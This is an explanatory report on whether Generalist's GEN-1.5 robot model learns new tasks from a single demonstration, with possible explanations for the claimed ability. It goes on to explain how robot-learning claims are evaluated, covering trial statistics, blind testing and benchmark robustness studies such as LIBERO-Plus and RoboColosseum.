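Generalist traces the aim of teaching robots by demonstration to a 1954 patent for the industrial robot Unimate, which an operator taught by guiding its arm, and to MIT's Copy Demo of 1970. *See Once, Then Act* (2025) credits the first formulation of one-shot imitation to researchers who later trained a neural network to stack blocks after a single demonstration. Others used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones.

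A paper on in-context imitation (ICLR 2026) describes two more recent systems. ICRT takes teleoperated demonstrations as input and continues the sequence with new robot movements, much as a language model continues a text. Vid2Robot generates movements from a video of a person. Both struggle in cluttered scenes, where the same movement could serve more than one purpose.

The developers of these systems trained them specifically to use demonstrations. The roboticist Chris Paxton thinks this is usually necessary, since the ability does not seem to arise naturally in robot models as it does in language models (Paxton, 2026, *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*). GEN-1.5 would be an exception if Generalist's account of its training is right.

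Generalist compares its result to GPT-3, which in 2020 averaged about 45% across a broad set of language tasks with one example in the prompt and up to 65% with about 100. GPT-3 also acquired this ability without being specifically trained for it. The higher scores aren't comparable, however, because GPT-3 was given its 100 examples in the prompt, while GEN-1.5 reached 83% through changes to its weights. A comparable test would put several recordings of the same task in GEN-1.5's context window, and Generalist gives no results for that.

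*Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) reports that Ted Xiao, who previously worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, called learning from one demonstration a "holy grail" of robotics and GEN-1.5 the best result so far. He made the same comparison to GPT-3, saying the jump in ability reminded him of first using it.

### What "never trained for" covers

Generalist says it did not explicitly train GEN-1.5 to learn from prompts. It made no changes to the architecture for that purpose, used no meta-learning and added no objective to encourage improvisation. The model trained on randomly chosen, continuous stretches of recorded work, so its training data never included the sudden jump from an inserted recording to the live scene. The company also says the result surprised it. GEN-1.5's ability is therefore emergent in two of the senses researchers use, since the developers neither aimed for it nor expected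 it.

Training may have rewarded this ability even if nobody at the company intended it to. The model learns to predict movements from what came just before, and someone packing boxes repeats nearly the same movements every few seconds. A model that uses what happened with the previous box will therefore better predict the movements for the next one.

The tasks may not have been new either. Generalist says that it did not engineer them into the pretraining data, but they could still have appeared there, since its recordings come from homes, warehouses and factories, where people often open jars and zippers. The company describes prompting as closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". A demonstration of a few seconds could hardly teach a robot to grasp from scratch, but it can show the robot which of many familiar skills to use.

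*Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites 2022 research which found that language models rely mostly on the format of the examples in a prompt and the range of possible answers, and less on which answer goes with which question.

Little evidence supports a sudden threshold. Generalist writes that "past a certain threshold of pretraining" adapting the model takes negligible effort. But it also reports that, over the eight months of pretraining, the number of gradient steps needed for a new task fell from hundreds to tens and finally to one, which sounds gradual. It reports no prompting results for smaller models or for earlier copies of this one, so nobody outside the company can tell when the ability appeared or whether it depends on size.

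### What a 0.15% change in the weights suggests

Ten gradient steps changed GEN-1.5's weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist concludes that fine-tuning slightly rearranges knowledge the model already has and does not build new representations. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before fine-tuning and $\Delta_k$ for the change made by step $k$, then the total relative change has an upper limit:

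$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{10}-\theta_0\rVert}{\lVert\theta_0\rVert} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert\Delta_1\rVert+\dots+\lVert\Delta_{10}\rVert}{\lVert\theta_0\rVert}$$

The company used settings similar to those for pretraining, which normally make each step tiny. Ten such steps can't change the weights much, so the figure would be small even if fine-tuning had taught the robot nothing. A small change spread over a very large number of weights can also alter behaviour considerably.

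The success rate is more informative than the distance. Ten training steps from random weights would not produce a robot that opens jars, so most of the skill must come from pretraining. One could measure how much by fine-tuning earlier copies of GEN-1.5 in the same way and comparing the results. Generalist also found that fine-tuning moved the weights in a different direction for each task. This counts against the idea that all tasks benefited from one general adjustment, such as getting used to a particular robot.

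*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) pretrained models on 500 or 5,000 hours of first-person human video before fine-tuning them on robot demonstrations. With the extra pretraining, the models generalized better from half as many demonstrations. GEN-1.5 reduced the number of demonstrations needed by much more.

### Two explanations based on the training data

Generalist says the cause is difficult to pinpoint and offers two hypotheses. The first comes from Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight characters with number labels, followed by a ninth that the model had to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either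 memorize the labels or find the same character among the eight and copy its label.

In some of the sequences, called "bursty", the character to be labelled appeared three times among the eight. Chan and colleagues then tested the models on characters they had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random for each sequence, so memorized labels were no help. Models trained on more bursty sequences did better on this test and worse at remembering labels from training. Performance on the test also improved as the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600. The models needed both burstiness and many rare characters to learn in context. Older recurrent networks never beat chance on the same data.

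Most of these models could either learn from context or remember labels well, but not both. The exception came when some characters were much more common than others, according to Zipf's law:

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

Here $x$ is a character's rank, with 1 for the most common, and $\alpha$ sets how uneven the distribution is. At $\alpha = 1$, roughly the value for natural languages, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the first. At this value, the models memorized the common characters and still learned from context when they were given unfamiliar ones.

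Physical work is plausibly both bursty and uneven. A cook picks up the same pan several times in a few minutes and then not again until the next day, and a household has a few objects that people handle constantly and many that they rarely touch. But Generalist has not published measurements of either property in its recordings, although it could calculate both from its own data.

The company's second hypothesis is that physical work consists of repetitive cycles and that the model learned to detect and continue them. Language models do something similar with pairs of attention heads like those Baherwani and colleagues observed. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) calls these induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that switching off the strongest 3% of them made language models lose between 50%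 and 77% of their recall when they had to follow a pattern from ten examples. If GEN-1.5 works this way, a physical prompt resembles the first cycle of a repetitive job, and the robot carries out the second.

Neither hypothesis requires human language. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested Evo2, a model trained mainly to predict the next letter in DNA. The model also inferred patterns from examples in its input, and did better with more examples. This makes it more believable that movement data could have the same effect.

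The hypotheses also overlap, because a cycle that repeats within 30 seconds is one form of burstiness, but they differ in what kind of repetition the model needs. To distinguish between them, researchers could adapt Chan and colleagues' experiment with characters to robot data. They would train models of the same size on the same number of hours of data, selected in different ways, and test each model on prompts for unfamiliar tasks.

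| Training recordings | Prediction if the model continues cycles | Prediction if burstiness and rare tasks are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A few tasks, each repeated back to back | Prompting works | Prompting fails |
| Many rare tasks that recur at irregular intervals | Prompting works poorly | Prompting works |
| No task recurs within 30 seconds | Prompting fails | Prompting fails |

If prompting still worked in the last case, both hypotheses would be wrong or at least incomplete. Instead of discarding recordings, researchers could also stop rewarding the model for predictions it can make by copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes such a method for text. These experiments would be difficult to run because GEN-1.5 trained for more than eight months, and a much smaller model might not learn from prompts at all. A mixed result is also quite possible. *Parallel Structures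 in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that language models benefit from both exact repetitions and looser parallels in their training text.

An easier experiment, which needs no new training, would be to put a jar and a pouch in front of the robot and change only the recording. In their survey *In-Context Learning for Robots*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) regard the first thing to check as whether the robot's behaviour changes appropriately when only the demonstration changes. Moving the objects would then show whether the robot copies the recorded path or pursues the same result. These tests would establish which behaviour needs explaining, but not what in the training data caused it.

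### Improvisation, recovery and luck

GEN-1.5 also does things that were not in its demonstrations. Generalist had reported such behaviour in April 2026 with GEN-1, a model pretrained on half a million hours of recordings from people wearing low-cost devices. After about an hour of robot data per task, GEN-1 averaged 99% success on a set of tasks, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining. The company described improvisation as responding creatively to unexpected situations, and listed it with reliability and speed as part of mastering a task.

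This description is too loose to test. Under a stricter one, a robot improvises if it achieves the aim of a task in a way that the demonstrations of that task don't show, because the situation calls for it. Recovery from an error is different, since the robot only has to return to the course it learned. When someone knocked a washer out of position in GEN-1's gripper, the robot sometimes put the washer down and picked it up again, which is recovery. At other times it pushed the washer partway into a slot to adjust its grip, which is closer to improvisation because the robot used the slot as a tool.

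Luck is harder to rule out, because robot models usually have some randomness in their movements, and over hundreds of attempts an odd movement will occasionally work. If a company then publishes its best videos, an accidental success can look planned. The way to check is to count how often the behaviour occurs when it is useful and when it isn't. Generalist presents its examples as videos and descriptions, without such counts.

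The best-known examples come from a model fine-tuned on five minutes of people brushing a block into a bowl. When given a banana in place of the brush, the robot used it to sweep the block. This is improvisation only in a modest sense, because the movement is much the same as with the brush, and robots had been using new objects in familiar movements since RT-2.

The robot's behaviour changed more with a dustpan. Li describes the robot pushing blocks onto it with the other hand, then lifting it and emptying it into the bowl. Sweeping with the dustpan's edge would have been closer to the demonstrations, so the robot did not just repeat the demonstrated movement with a different tool. Generalist adds that the robot used the dustpan in various ways, which makes it less likely that this was a single lucky run.

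In a third example, the company fine-tuned the model for one gradient step on putting a block into a bowl, then covered the bowl with a piece of paper. The robot took the paper off, put the block in, and sometimes put the paper back on top. Putting the paper back does not serve the task unless the person wanted the bowl covered. To check that the robot did not remove the paper by luck, one could place the paper beside the bowl in half of the attempts. A robot that responds to the obstacle would not move the paper in those attempts.

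Some models that had learned only to put one block into one bowl also sorted several blocks by colour or type without being asked to. This may be the clearest example of behaviour that comes from pretraining, since the pretraining data presumably shows people tidying things into groups. It is not improvisation, because the sorting does not solve any problem in the task.

Generalist reports that improvisation is stronger with fewer fine-tuning steps, probably because the model stays closer to what it learned in pretraining. If so, how new these behaviours are depends mainly on what the pretraining data contain.

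### Searching 1,891,392 scenes

To find out whether the model had already seen a dustpan used in this way, Generalist searched its pretraining data. It used a "nearest neighbor language search" over 1,891,392 scenes and published the closest matches, which it says bear little resemblance to the task. The company does not describe the method further. Searches of this type usually turn a description of each scene into a list of numbers, do the same with a description of the task, and rank the scenes by how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

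$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the list for the task and $d$ is the list for a scene. Two descriptions with similar meanings score close to 1 even if they share no words, so the search can find "scooping up crumbs" when someone looks for "lifting a block with a dustpan".

However, it can only find what the descriptions mention. GEN-1's training data totalled more than half a million hours, and if the 1,891,392 scenes cover a similar amount, the average scene lasts about 16 minutes. A description such as "cleaning a kitchen" would leave out most of what happens in that time, perhaps including ten seconds of using a dustpan.

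The search may also miss similar movements with different objects. Someone who pushes chopped onions onto a knife blade and tips them into a pan makes nearly the same sequence of contacts as the robot with its block and dustpan, but a description of cooking would probably rank low in a search for a dustpan. Comparing the recorded hand movements or the video itself would be more likely to find such cases.

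People use dustpans at home every day to lift things and tip them out, so the claim that no recording shows a dustpan "used this way" is also too narrowly worded. It would still be true if the data contained many people emptying dirt from a dustpan into a bin but nobody emptying a toy block into a bowl. Physical Intelligence searched for air fryers and found recordings that partly explained its result. Generalist's search turned up nothing comparable, which is some evidence that the behaviour is new, but the company would have missed a match that its descriptions did not mention.

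### When nobody wanted the extra behaviour

A robot that departs from its demonstrations can be useful or a nuisance, depending on what its user wants. Sorting blocks by colour helps someone tidying a playroom, but it is a fault in a factory that packs mixed colours into each box, and the user would have no reason to expect it from the five minutes of demonstrations. When Generalist announced GEN-1, it acknowledged that emergent behaviours can be a strength but are "also at times a liability", because they are physical actions with real consequences and only the user can define success.

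The difficulty is partly that a demonstration doesn't show which of its details matter. If a person picks up a mug by its handle and puts it on a shelf, the robot can't determine from the recording alone whether the handle matters. Li and colleagues call this prompt ambiguity and resolve it by convention. Their robot should copy the type of action, the choice of object, the order of the steps and the way of holding things, but ignore the exact positions, the person's speed and reach, and the background. They then collected training data in which only the features to be copied affected the task. This convention is reasonable, but a user who needs the robot to copy the speed of a pour would want a different one.

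GEN-1.5 has no such stated convention. What it copies and what it changes depends on habits from pretraining, which the company can adjust only indirectly. More fine-tuning, for example, keeps the robot closer to the demonstrations, but it would also remove some of the behaviour that helps when a brick gets stuck to the gripper or a sheet of paper is in the way.

Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, which announced a competing model in August 2026, gives examples of departures from a demonstration that most people would welcome. After a person demonstrated watering a plant with a watering can, the robot used a cup of water when that was all it had. After another demonstration, in which a person filled a glass with juice, the robot only topped up its own glass because it was already nearly full. When a demonstrator dropped an egg too early and made a mess, the robot did that step with a controlled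 movement. Skild AI says that S1 treats a demonstration as a description of the goal. That works well for the egg, but it would be wrong for a laboratory procedure in which the exact method matters.

### Outside tests and similar results

No laboratory outside the company appears to have published a test of GEN-1.5 by early December 2026. Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes that the claims about speed and generalization rest on the company's word. The company's statements about what the pretraining data lacked are also unverified, and outsiders could check them only with access to the data. Similar results from other groups make the general claim more plausible, though most of these groups trained their models to follow demonstrations.

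The closest comparison is S1, which Skild AI trained on episodes in which a video demonstration was the only description of the task. In a controlled test, the company trained one set of models this way and another on written instructions, with the same data and computing power. With 100,000 hours of data, the models that followed videos completed 66% of the steps in unfamiliar tasks, compared with 9% for those that followed written instructions. On a new task, one video worked about as well as fine-tuning on 380 demonstrations. S1 also attempted tasks lasting up to ten minutes, such as potting a plant and cooking pancakes.

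The 66% is the share of individual steps that succeeded, and people intervened after each failure so that the robot could try the next step, so it is not comparable to GEN-1.5's 59%. If each step had a 66% chance of success independently of the others, the robot would complete a ten-step task without help 1.6% of the time. Skild AI argues that rival systems, including GEN-1.5, mostly handle tasks that are short or already in their training data. Skild AI has an interest in saying so, but Generalist also describes its own tasks as simple and short.

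Researchers have also connected GPT-6 Astra to robots without fine-tuning it for the purpose, with conflicting results. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the model on 340 simulated task set-ups, with and without a demonstration from a different layout of the same task. A demonstration in images and movements lowered the success rate from 22.9% to 17.9%, and one in text lowered it to 12.9%. The researchers suggest that the model may have copied positions from the demonstration that were wrong for the new layout, or that it lacked precision, which a demonstration doesn't improve.

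Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboICL*, got the opposite result with the same model. They split each demonstration into short blocks containing the view before, the movement, a report of what was carried out and the view after. They recorded the robot's own attempts in the same format so that the model could compare the two. On three tasks with a real robot, average progress rose from 14 to 63 points out of 100 with one demonstration and to 79 with three. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, also saw improvement with GPT-6 Astra on a real robot, though with only three attempts per condition. Human video alone was enough to pick up a towel or a notebook. For unscrewing a bottle cap, robot video helped, and adding the recorded movements helped further.

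| System and tasks | Measure | Without a demonstration | With one |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, unfamiliar tasks | Steps completed | 9% (written instructions) | 66% |
| SimpleICL, the model from Li and colleagues, new simulated tasks | Success rate | 26% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated tasks | Success rate | 22.9% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra with RoboICL, three real tasks | Average progress | 14 | 63 |
| GPT-6 Astra, picking up a towel or notebook | Successful attempts | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
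| GEN-1.5, ten short tasks | Success rate | Not reported | 59% |

The conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that the format of a demonstration can determine whether it helps, although the two studies also used different tasks and controls. A poor result may therefore reflect how the example was presented more than the model's ability to learn from it. The improvements also show that a model can use a physical demonstration without pretraining on hundreds of thousands of hours of manipulation. Movement data with bursts or cycles may explain GEN-1.5's ability, but a general model can apparently acquire a similar ability in another way.

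## How claims about robots are tested

In one experiment with GPT-6 Astra, the robot picked up a towel or notebook in four of six attempts after a demonstration and in none of six without one. Six attempts give only a rough estimate, since four successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 30% to 90%. Robot trials are slow because someone has to put every object back after each attempt, so many published results are based on a few dozen runs. Results from many runs can still be misleading if the model has memorized the test scene, or if its developers chose the tasks, the videos and the scoring method.

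### What 20 attempts can show

Suppose a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts. Its measured success rate is 80%, but the rate it would reach over thousands of attempts could be well above or below that. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, which they construct so that it contains the true rate in about 95 of 100 experiments. For a measured rate $\hat p$ in $n$ attempts, one common version, the Wilson interval, is

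$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$. For 16 successes in 20, it runs from about 58% to 92%. With the same measured rate in 50 attempts it runs from 67% to 89%, and in 200 attempts from 74% to 85%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many attempts.

Comparing two models is harder still, because both measurements are uncertain. If two models each have a true success rate of 70% and each makes 20 attempts, their results will differ by four or more successes over a fifth of the time. A result of 16 against 12 is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. Even with 50 attempts each, if success rates are near 50%, a conventional statistical test will detect a difference four times in five only when the difference is about 28 percentage points or more.

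These calculations assume that conditions stay the same from one attempt to the next. In a laboratory, sunlight moves across the table, grippers wear down, and an operator who hopes for a good result may place the cup where it is slightly easier to grasp. If researchers test the old model in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, any of these changes can look like progress. Running the models in random order spreads these effects evenly across them. Blind testing, in which the operator doesn't know which model is running, prevents the operator's hopes from affecting the placement or the scoring.

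The choice of when to stop testing also affects the risk of a false positive. If researchers run an ordinary significance test at five evenly spaced points during an experiment and stop as soon as it shows a difference, they will find a difference between two identical models about 14% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. They can avoid this by fixing the number of attempts in advance, or by using a sequential test, which applies a stricter threshold at each check so that the total risk of a false positive stays at 5%.

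### Toyota's blind trials

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) applied these precautions to test whether pretraining on many tasks helps a robot learn a particular one. The researchers pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and fine-tuned copies of it on single tasks. They compared each copy with a model of the same design trained only on that task. The comparison covered 1,800 attempts on real two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation.

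On the real robots, each model got 50 attempts per task and condition. The operator set up one arrangement of objects and ran every model on it once, in random order and without knowing which was which, before moving to the next. To reset the objects accurately, the operator matched the live camera picture to an overlaid image of the intended scene. Operators scored each attempt by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 attempts and found discrepancies of 2.3% for overall success and 6.3% for the individual questions. The researchers compared success rates with a sequential test and required stronger evidence when they compared more than two models at once.

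Averaged over tasks, the models that were pretrained and then fine-tuned did better than the single-task models. On individual tasks the advantage was often too small to detect, even with this many trials. Of 16 simulated tasks included in pretraining, the fine-tuned model was clearly better on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 when the researchers changed conditions such as lighting, textures and camera positions. On five long real-world tasks that were new to the model, such as coring and slicing an apple, the difference was clear on two for success rate and on four for steps completed. Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a new task by a factor of three to five. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model did not consistently beat the single-task models.

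In simulation, the Toyota team also found that the share of steps completed on new tasks rose smoothly with more pretraining data. But its largest dataset was less than 1% of the 270,000 hours used for GEN-0, so a sudden jump could still occur with more data.

The researchers acknowledge a gap in their own statistics. The chance that a model succeeds after training on a given dataset is

$$p(\text{success}\mid \text{data}) = \int p_{\text{eval}}(\text{success}\mid w)\; p_{\text{train}}(w \mid \text{data})\, dw$$

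where $w$ stands for the weights that training happens to produce. Fifty attempts with one trained model measure only the first factor. The second varies with the random seed, and measuring it would require training and testing the model many times over. The experiments on seeds with small language models suggest that it can be large.

After the trials, the team found a coding error that had wrongly scaled some of the pretraining data. Repeating the real-world tests would have cost too much, so they checked the error's effect in a smaller simulation. It made little difference under normal conditions, but the corrected model did better under changed ones. The team found that data-processing choices such as scaling often matter more than network design, and warned of a significant risk that many robotics papers are "measuring statistical noise". That warning seems fair for any paper that reports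 a ten-point gain from 20 trials.

### Moving the objects and the camera

More trials don't help if the model has memorized the scene in every trial. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO, the most widely used simulated benchmark for VLAs, tests models on the same tasks they were trained on, with the same objects, instructions and backgrounds. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice, so a model can score above 90% by replaying what it learned.

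Zhou and colleagues built a version of an existing simulated test that changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the instruction, the task or the surroundings. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, all of which succeed in most attempts on the original. Changing the positions or the task brought success close to zero, except that π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks after the objects had moved. When they moved an object gradually farther, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4.

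Some individual failures are more revealing than the averages. The researchers told a robot to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, then removed the bottle. The arm went to the bottle's usual place and closed on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot picked up the salad dressing as usual. It could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it failed when a single instruction called for both. π0.7's developers say their model can handle this kind of combination.

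*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader set of tests on ten openly available models, varying one of seven things at a time: camera, robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background, image noise and object layout. The table gives success rates for five of the models and four of the changes.

| Model | Original test | Camera moved | New starting pose | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved |
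|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 70.4% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 70.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 34.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and UniVLA are within three points of each other on the original test, but their scores with a moved camera range from 4% to 60%. Part of the reason is that OpenVLA-OFT also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist, and the test moves only the outside camera. A version without the wrist camera scored 16.8%.

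Models scored well on reworded instructions, but Fei and colleagues suspected that some were hardly using the words. When they left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. This alone is not strong evidence of a flaw if each training scene goes with only one task, because the model can then infer the task from the image, a shortcut that Yang and colleagues describe. In a stronger test, Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots usually still picked up the original object.

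Newer models do better, though unevenly. In May 2026, *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* reported 66.0% with a new starting pose, 69.7% with a moved camera and 82.1% with a changed layout. *ΔWAM* (2026), from October, reports 96.2%, 60.9% and 58.4% on the same three tests. The best scores among Fei and colleagues' ten models were 50.3%, 66.4% and 77.1%, so most of the progress has been on the starting pose. (*ΔWAM* also gives an overall score of 87.8%. With the usual mix of test scenes, its separate scores would allow at most about 83%.)

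A high score also means less if the model has trained on the kinds of changes used in the test. The official rule, as *DIVA* (2026) explains, is to train only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations and on none of the 10,030 altered scenes. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that the score of a model trained on the normal camera view fell from 91.1% to 16.8% when the camera moved. Training on the same scenes redrawn from other viewpoints, with an added objective that the movements should agree between views, raised the score with the moved camera to 87.2%. This is a sensible way to build a robot that tolerates a knocked camera, but the higher score is little evidence of how the robot would cope with a change its developers had not thought of.

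All these tests take place in simulation, on models fine-tuned with a narrow set of demonstrations, which encourages memorizing. A broadly trained model may do better. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on real robots with some comparable changes. They gave it 14 sequences of instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, and it followed far more of them than the company's older models did. In another test, all the models could "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 did much better than the others when asked to pick up the object one would use to eat soup. However, the company chose these rooms and phrases itself, and someone else might have chosen ones that suited the model less.

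### Trials by outsiders

Developers know which camera position, lighting and phrasing suit their own model, and can adjust all three before the test. Half an hour of rewording, for example, raised π0.7's success rate on an air fryer task from 5% to 95%. Outside testers don't know what suits the model, and usually have no stake in the result.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared robot-control models in pairs at seven universities that own the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, a central server picked two models at random. An evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction, and ran both models from the same starting arrangement without knowing which they were. The evaluator then scored each model's progress from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained the choice. Because the models ran on remote servers, companies could take part without releasing their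 weights.

To turn such choices into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each robot model an ability $\theta$ and estimates the abilities that best fit all the results:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

A model that leads by one point in $\theta$ is expected to win 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues extended the formula to allow for tasks that are harder for some models than others, because when two models both fail at an impossible task, the result doesn't show which is better.

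Evaluators for *RoboArena* collected 612 blind comparisons between pairs of models, drawn from a pool of seven. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five models on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The ranking from the blind pairs matched the full results better than the ranking from a conventional test did, which used 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per model. This check favours *RoboArena* somewhat, because the full results include the same tasks and attempts as the pairs, while the conventional test used different tasks. Varied scenes still plausibly give a better picture of a general-purpose robot than one laboratory's table does. However, when every evaluator invents a new task, nobody can isolate the effect of a single change, such as moving the camera.

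*RoboArena* is not wholly independent of the companies either. Sergey Levine and Karl Pertsch co-wrote both *RoboArena* and the π0.7 paper, and the models tested included versions of π0. This overlap makes blind scoring more important.

The largest outside test so far is *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ran from 17 September to 28 October 2026. Hired full-time operators made 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. They compared five VLAs, including π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, with three general AI models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The operators made up tasks from whatever was at hand, and nobody fine-tuned a model for a particular task.

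In 901 comparisons between a general model and a VLA, the general model got further in 394, the VLA in 265, and the rest were ties. But no system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any of six task categories, such as stacking or opening things. Across all systems, the success rate was 30.7% on the tasks that operators had rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest.

These figures are far below the 60% to 80% that Ai and colleagues report for π0.7 on new tasks. The results aren't directly comparable, because Nguyen and colleagues tested an older model, π0.5, on different robots and tasks. Their operators also chose tasks without considering what each model's developers had prepared for. Until outsiders test π0.7 in the same way, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from a better model and how much from easier test conditions.

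Even here, MolmoAct2 may have had an advantage. It outperformed the other four VLAs in all six categories, and Jiafei Duan, the study's corresponding author, helped to develop it. Operators could not favour it, because they didn't know which model was running. But on two of the robots, the VLAs had trained on data from the MolmoAct2 project, and one of those robots used the project's camera and arm layout.

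In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned each VLA on the same 100 new demonstrations per task. π0.5 then performed best on two types of robot, and GR00T N1.7 performed best on a third. On the Franka arm, π0.5 had ranked last of the five VLAs in the blind comparisons but ranked first after fine-tuning. The best robot model may therefore depend on whether the buyer intends to train it further.

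The number of comparisons a ranking needs also depends on the robot. The researchers split the sites into two random halves and ranked the models separately in each. On two types of robot, about 85% of the pairs of models came out in the same order in both halves. On the cheapest arm, only 59% did, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

### Videos, partial credit and speed

A video proves that a robot did something once. A robot that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, which is enough to make a video. Researchers can fix this by publishing the number of attempts along with the recordings, including the failures. Numbers can have the same problem, as when NVIDIA counted the tasks that GR00T 2 completed at least once.

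The choice of tasks can have a similar effect. After fine-tuning in Nguyen and colleagues' study, a model called LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer with a Franka arm in 25 of 25 attempts but never put a marker in a holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but put the marker in the holder 88% of the time. By reporting only the task its model did better on, either developer could truthfully say that its model had beaten the other.

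The choice of score can also change how models rank. Task progress gives credit for completed steps, which helps when the tasks are so hard that every model fails. For instance, no VLA completed any of five tasks on a humanoid robot, but average progress ranged from 13% to 23%. The averages for five tasks on a two-armed robot show the disadvantage of scoring by progress.

| Model | Task progress | Success rate |
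|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 93.6% |
| G0.5 | 89.1% | 75.2% |
| MolmoAct2 | 72.1% | 49.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 52.6% | 20.0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 48.3% | 30.4% |

GR00T N1.7 ranks fourth by progress and last by success rate. It often completed most of a task without finishing, while LingBot-VLA v2 finished some tasks and made almost no progress on others. (Operators stopped each of these models early on one task for safety, and the researchers scored the missing attempts as zero.) Which model is better depends on how useful a partly finished task is. MolmoAct2 nearly closed a laptop in 24 of 25 attempts but shut it completely in only seven. A person could easily finish closing the laptop, but a freezer door left slightly open could let the food thaw.

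Neither score takes account of speed. Throughput, the number of successes per hour, does. For a success rate $p$ and an average of $t$ seconds per attempt, including failed ones, it is

$$\text{successes per hour} = \frac{3600\,p}{t}$$

A robot that succeeds 90% of the time and takes three minutes per attempt completes 18 tasks an hour, while one that succeeds 75% of the time and takes a minute and a half per attempt completes 30. A warehouse might prefer the second robot if a failed attempt only wastes time, but it would be a poor choice for carrying wine glasses, which a failed attempt could break.

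Ai and colleagues report both success rate and throughput for π0.7 on folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It succeeded about as often as older models that the company had trained separately for each task, but it had more successes per hour on the hardest laundry and on boxes. Success rates alone would not show this advantage.

A robot's speed can also affect its success rate when attempts have a time limit. The Toyota researchers were puzzled that their robots turned a mug upright more often in reality than in simulation, where tasks are usually easier. The simulator stopped each attempt after a fixed time, but the human operators had let the real robots continue. When the researchers applied the simulator's limit to the real attempts, the success rate was about as low as in simulation.

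### What a report should disclose

A reader could judge most claims that a robot has an unexpected skill from six pieces of information. The main reports from 2026 supply some of the six.

- The number of attempts and successes on each task, with the time limit and the rule for stopping. The human-video study by Kareer and colleagues gives 20 to 40 trials per experiment, enough to detect large effects only.
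- The result without the ingredient that supposedly produced the skill. Kareer and colleagues and Skild AI both report this. Generalist has not said how often GEN-1.5 does its ten tasks without a demonstration.
- All the help the robot received, including coaching and rewritten instructions. Ai and colleagues show coached and uncoached results side by side, but the half hour of rewording came to light in an interview.
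- The closest matches in the training data, and how the developers searched for them. The developers of π0.7 and GEN-1.5 both published matches, though Generalist says little about its method.
- Success rate, task progress and time for the same attempts. For π0.7, the main results give task progress on the air fryer and bagel tasks, and success rates on the short new ones.
- Who ran the trials, whether they knew which model was running, and whether outsiders can repeat them. The blind trials of autumn 2026 included π0.5, but neither π0.7 nor GEN-1.5.

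## Predicting a drug's effect with a model of single cells

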